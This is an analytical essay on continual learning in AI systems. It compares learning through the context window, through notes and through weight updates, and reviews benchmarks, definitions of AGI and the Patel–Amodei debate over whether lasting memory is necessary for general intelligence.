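*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, ranks them on a scale of learning autonomy. At the lowest level, predefined rules determine what an agent learns from and when. At the second, the agent decides this itself, but only within a given family of tasks, as the chess program does. At the third, its way of learning has to work in unfamiliar domains without a person designing a new procedure for each. Agents above that level plan their own research, and those at the top also choose the research problems. The step into unfamiliar domains is the one that adds generality. The paper places Codex and Claude Cowork at the lowest level, with signs of the second, because people designed their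 memory systems but the agents choose some of what to keep.

It is less clear whether a general system needs to diagnose itself. People often misjudge what they lack, students practise much of what their teachers choose, and children learn to speak without diagnosing anything. But a system that could never tell when it was failing would need somebody else to notice every gap. Some self-diagnosis is probably necessary in practice, but it comes in degrees. It also isn't specific to finetuning, since a model can use it to decide what to write in its notes.

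### Keeping earlier skills

Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and SEAL did nothing to prevent it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, which introduces the company the two founded to build agents that learn continuously. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that lasting learning in the weights may be closer than people assume. Both claims are forecasts, and Sutton has a commercial interest in his.

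The practitioner's drive never had this problem, because saving a new file doesn't damage the old ones. A script that trained and saved a specialist for every new game could keep adding skills until the disk was full. Keeping old skills while adding new ones therefore can't be sufficient for generality. With the drive, training on game 601 doesn't improve play in game 12 or help with starting game 602. Definitions of continual learning usually require this kind of transfer as well as retention.

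A person who can no longer form lasting memories can still hold a conversation and solve a puzzle they have never seen, although they could hardly learn a new job. Most people would hesitate to say that this person lacks general intelligence. Lasting memory isn't necessary for generality if that means the range of problems a system can handle in an afternoon, but lasting memory of some kind clearly is necessary if generality means the range of things a system could become good at in a year.

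### Definitions that make learning central

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can produce high skill in a system that hardly generalises. He defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far it had to generalise. The drive has a lot of skill but almost no ability to acquire more. Suppose two networks start with the same knowledge and reach the same score on game 601, one after ten minutes of play and the other after ten years' worth. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent.

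This supports the practitioner's emphasis on new tasks, but not the emphasis on finetuning. Efficiency is a matter of degree, so the definition sets no threshold, and it doesn't require a system to learn by changing its weights. Finetuning may even count against a system, because it often needs hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, while a prompt may need only a few.

The definition also has critics. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests built on the definition could end up measuring aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

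*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures what a system can do, and includes learning among the abilities it should have. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score has ten parts, worth 10 points each, taken from a theory of human abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing long-term memories. To test this ability, a tester might introduce the system to somebody and ask for her name the next day, or teach it a format for balance sheets and check whether it still uses the format later that week.

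Hendrycks and colleagues describe the use of huge context windows to make up for missing memory as a "capability contortion". They argue that it takes a lot of compute, can overload the model's attention and fails on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest instead a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in, which is close to what the practitioner asked for.

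Their scoring doesn't make memory a threshold, however. A system with full marks for everything else and zero for memory storage would score 90%. They warn that a system with such a score would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the results with averages that don't let strengths compensate for weaknesses, such as the geometric mean. With ten equally weighted scores, one zero brings the geometric mean down to zero. If the same system scored 1% for memory, it would get

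$$\left(1^9 \times 0.01\right)^{1/10} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. The formula turns a barely noticeable improvement in memory into a leap of 63 points, so the apparent threshold comes from the choice of average.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI systems should learn from long streams of their own experience, whereas most chatbots carry little or nothing from one conversation to the next. Its main example of what experience can add is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs and produced another 100 million by interacting with a proof system. The paper also points out that an AI trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have approached physics in Newton's terms, and that people moved beyond Newton's physics by testing ideas against the world.

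These are arguments that experience is necessary for going beyond what people know. Silver and Sutton don't claim it is necessary for generality, and they say language models trained on human data have already achieved "a sweeping level of generality". They add in a footnote that a system may adapt by any means, including changes to its weights and learning in context.

### Six months on the job

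The best-known argument that current models lack something essential comes from Patel (2025), who called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Patel draws on his everyday work, where he can't train a model as he would an employee. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. A model may do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he can't keep helping it improve.

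He put this to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Amodei answered that broad training already gives models many skills that a person would have to pick up at work, and that learning in context can supply much of the rest. A million tokens, he said, "can be days of human learning". A new programmer may need six months to learn a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context. Amodei thought these two kinds of learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he wasn't sure. He also said Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

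Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the code itself records most of what a programmer needs to know. He also said that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had stayed roughly the same since, and that people found models less able to use very long contexts. Amodei replied that longer contexts are an engineering problem, which companies can solve by training models at those context lengths and finding the memory to run them.

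Much of this disagreement is about how much of what an employee learns in six months is recorded where a model could read it. For code, most of it is. For video editing, Amodei suggested that a model could study the earlier interviews, the history of edits and what viewers wrote, and could ask the staff questions. That might be enough, but neither man had a test of it. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the answer. Part of his case was that models can earn trillions of dollars without continual learning, but they could do that without being general.

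Patel argues in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that lasting learning has to change the model's weights. A model can practise programming in thousands of copies of the same project, but it can't replay an election or the founding of a business, so it has to learn from scarce real-world experience. Ordinary weight updates need too much data for that, which is why Cursor Tab learns a single task from all its users' combined data. Patel discusses on-policy self-distillation as a possible solution. After a model had worked on a project for a week and filled its context with what it found out, engineers would train a fresh copy without that context to match the experienced model's predictions.

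In that scheme, the model learns in context, and finetuning makes the result permanent. Even this argument for changing the weights relies on something like "the equivalent" to do the learning first.

Other researchers don't look for a threshold. *Levels of AGI*, a scheme from 2023, grades systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they cover. According to *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the scheme judges capabilities rather than the mechanisms behind them, and grades autonomy separately. A model that learned a job from its notes would therefore get as much credit as one that learned it by changing its weights.

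Even if generality is a matter of degree, one ability can make a large difference to it. If most jobs take months to learn, a model that retains nothing will get low grades for most of them, and lasting memory would raise many of those grades at once. Patel's word "bottleneck" describes this well. His argument gives good reason to expect a large gain from lasting memory, but it doesn't show that a system without it isn't general at all.

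### Context, notes and weights compared

*Continual Learning Exam* uses one formula for every way in which a system can learn from experience:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the weights after $n$ updates, $s_n$ is whatever the harness has kept outside the weights, such as notes, $e_n$ is the new experience, and $U_n$ is the update procedure. Finetuning changes $\theta$ and note-taking changes $s$. Either can count as continual learning if it improves later work, but they differ in practice, and both differ from leaving the whole history in the context window.

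| | Context | Notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Limited by the window | Almost unlimited, but the model can use only what the harness loads | Large but fixed, and shared with everything else the model knows |
| Persistence | Until the harness clears or shortens it | Until somebody deletes or rewrites them | Until later training overwrites it |
| Cost | No training, but memory and computation for every token | Little to store, but tokens each time the model reads them | A training run, then no extra cost per use |
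| Common failure | Worse performance at great length | Stale or irrelevant notes | Forgetting, and narrow generalisation |

The costs are easiest to see in an example that Patel gives. Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, needs about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context. Its 16-bit weights absorbed 15 trillion tokens during training, which leaves them only

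$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 16}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.075 \text{ bits}$$

for each token. The context therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage per token. At that rate, a million-token context would fill 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the weights themselves take up, and every user would need a separate one. Newer designs shrink the context considerably, so the ratio is an illustration and not a law.

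The amount of information a context stores per token overstates how much useful knowledge it holds, because much of that information is detail the model will never need. Patel suspects that compressing experience into the weights helps a model generalise, because it has to keep the useful patterns and drop the rest.

Notes are much smaller than the context they summarise, but Patel doubts that they can pass on a skill. He compares passing on notes to a student trying a saxophone once, writing down what went wrong and handing the instrument to another beginner. The comparison works for skills that people can't put into words, but less well for facts, such as which door in a game is a trap, or for skills that a model can write down as a program. Astra wrote code that found routes through a maze, and a later copy could have run that code without learning to find routes.

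Written notes can also move to a different model, whereas a weight update generally fits only the network it was made for. *Learning on the Job* (2026) includes tests of whether stored memories carry over between models. However, a model using notes has to judge when they are relevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, which reports one user's impressions, describes models that bring up a saved note in conversations where it has no place. It says newer models are generally better at avoiding this, though Kimi K2.5 still does it.

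### Which kind of learning generalises better

A model that has learned a fact in one form should be able to use it in another. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) tests what models can do with the same invented information when it is given in context or through finetuning.

One dataset described fictional celebrities, for example by stating that a certain person directed a certain film. For some of them, the name always came before the description. After the team finetuned a model on these statements, it almost never picked the right name when given a description. It tended to pick the names of other celebrities, which had come after descriptions in the training data. With the whole dataset in context, the model got nearly every answer right.

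The advantage of context was smaller but still clear when the statements used nonsense words. Given "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Context also did better on syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements. In a larger invented world of 110 categories, context was moderately better overall, but it helped very little when the training material gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else about the category.

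The team then improved finetuning by having a model read the training material in context and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the finetuning data. The finetuned model now did about as well as one with the material in context, and in many cases better. SEAL's lists of implications work in much the same way, with a model making the inferences in context and finetuning storing them.

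Most of these tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. For the largest datasets, the team put only an eighth of the documents in context, because the model performed worse as the context grew. The results therefore favour context when a model can handle all the material at once, but they don't show what happens with a year of records.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different pattern. It used artificial languages, each defined by a set of grammar rules, to test whether a model had learned the rules from examples. Finetuning did better than in-context learning on new strings of the same kind as the examples, and the two did equally well on strings of a different kind. In-context learning also depended more on which tokens made up the language, even when the grammar stayed the same.

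The two studies are compatible, because connecting separate facts is a different task from learning a regular pattern. Which method generalises better depends on the material and on whether someone has worked out its implications before training.

### Learning across a sequence of tasks

To find out whether experience helps, one has to separate what a system learned along the way from what it could already do. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, do this by running each system twice. (Their benchmark is unrelated to CL-bench, the test with invented laws.) In one run the system keeps its experience from task to task, and in the other it starts each task afresh. If $r_{\text{kept}}$ and $r_{\text{fresh}}$ are its average scores and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, its gain is

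$$\frac{r_{\text{kept}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

A system that scores 0.40 afresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%.

In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels. A column named "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers these details needs fewer queries to answer later questions. Halfway through, somebody renames the tables and reformats some columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

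The results for two models show how much the form of memory matters:

| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain (%) | Average cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which compacts long histories | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | 20.2 | 18.3 |
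| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, which compacts long histories | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which keeps a playbook | 8.6 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 | 14.3 |

The best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than the notepads and the playbook, but Mem0 matched the full history in gain and cost. The benchmark also suits full histories, because each sequence is only tens of tasks long. A history of several months would be far harder to fit into a context window.

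The notepad's one advantage was that Sonnet with a notepad kept the most useful knowledge when conditions changed, though Sonnet with its full history adapted faster afterwards. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no gain just after a change, so most of what it learned seems to have applied only to the previous conditions.

*Continual Learning Exam* uses longer assignments from professional work. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent has to pass one to reach the next. In one task, an engineer's assistant first lists the bug fixes that an old processor design is missing. Later it must reuse that list to diagnose a faulty counter, write patches, check the design's security and draft a notice for customers. The weights stay fixed, but the harness can carry notes and skills between levels and between tasks.

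The best of 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels when it got feedback and a second attempt after a failure. It finished all five levels in 28 tasks (23.3%). The harness made a large difference here too. With the same six models, one open harness averaged 28.2% and another 16.8%.

These scores are weak evidence about learning. A submission must meet every item on a checklist that averages 27 items, so an agent can fail through one mistake unrelated to memory. Opus 5 reached levels one to five in 120, 103, 68, 47 and 40 tasks, and passed them in 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of those tasks. If it were failing to carry knowledge forward, we might expect these rates to keep falling as the levels built on each other, and they don't. But the tasks in which it reached later levels were probably easier, which could hide such a fall. The benchmark's creators say that a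 fairer test of memory would reset the harness before every task and compare the results.

Neither benchmark included a system that updates its own weights. Patel may be right that work lasting months will require such a system, but he argues from the resources that long contexts need and the limits of notes, not from a direct comparison over months.
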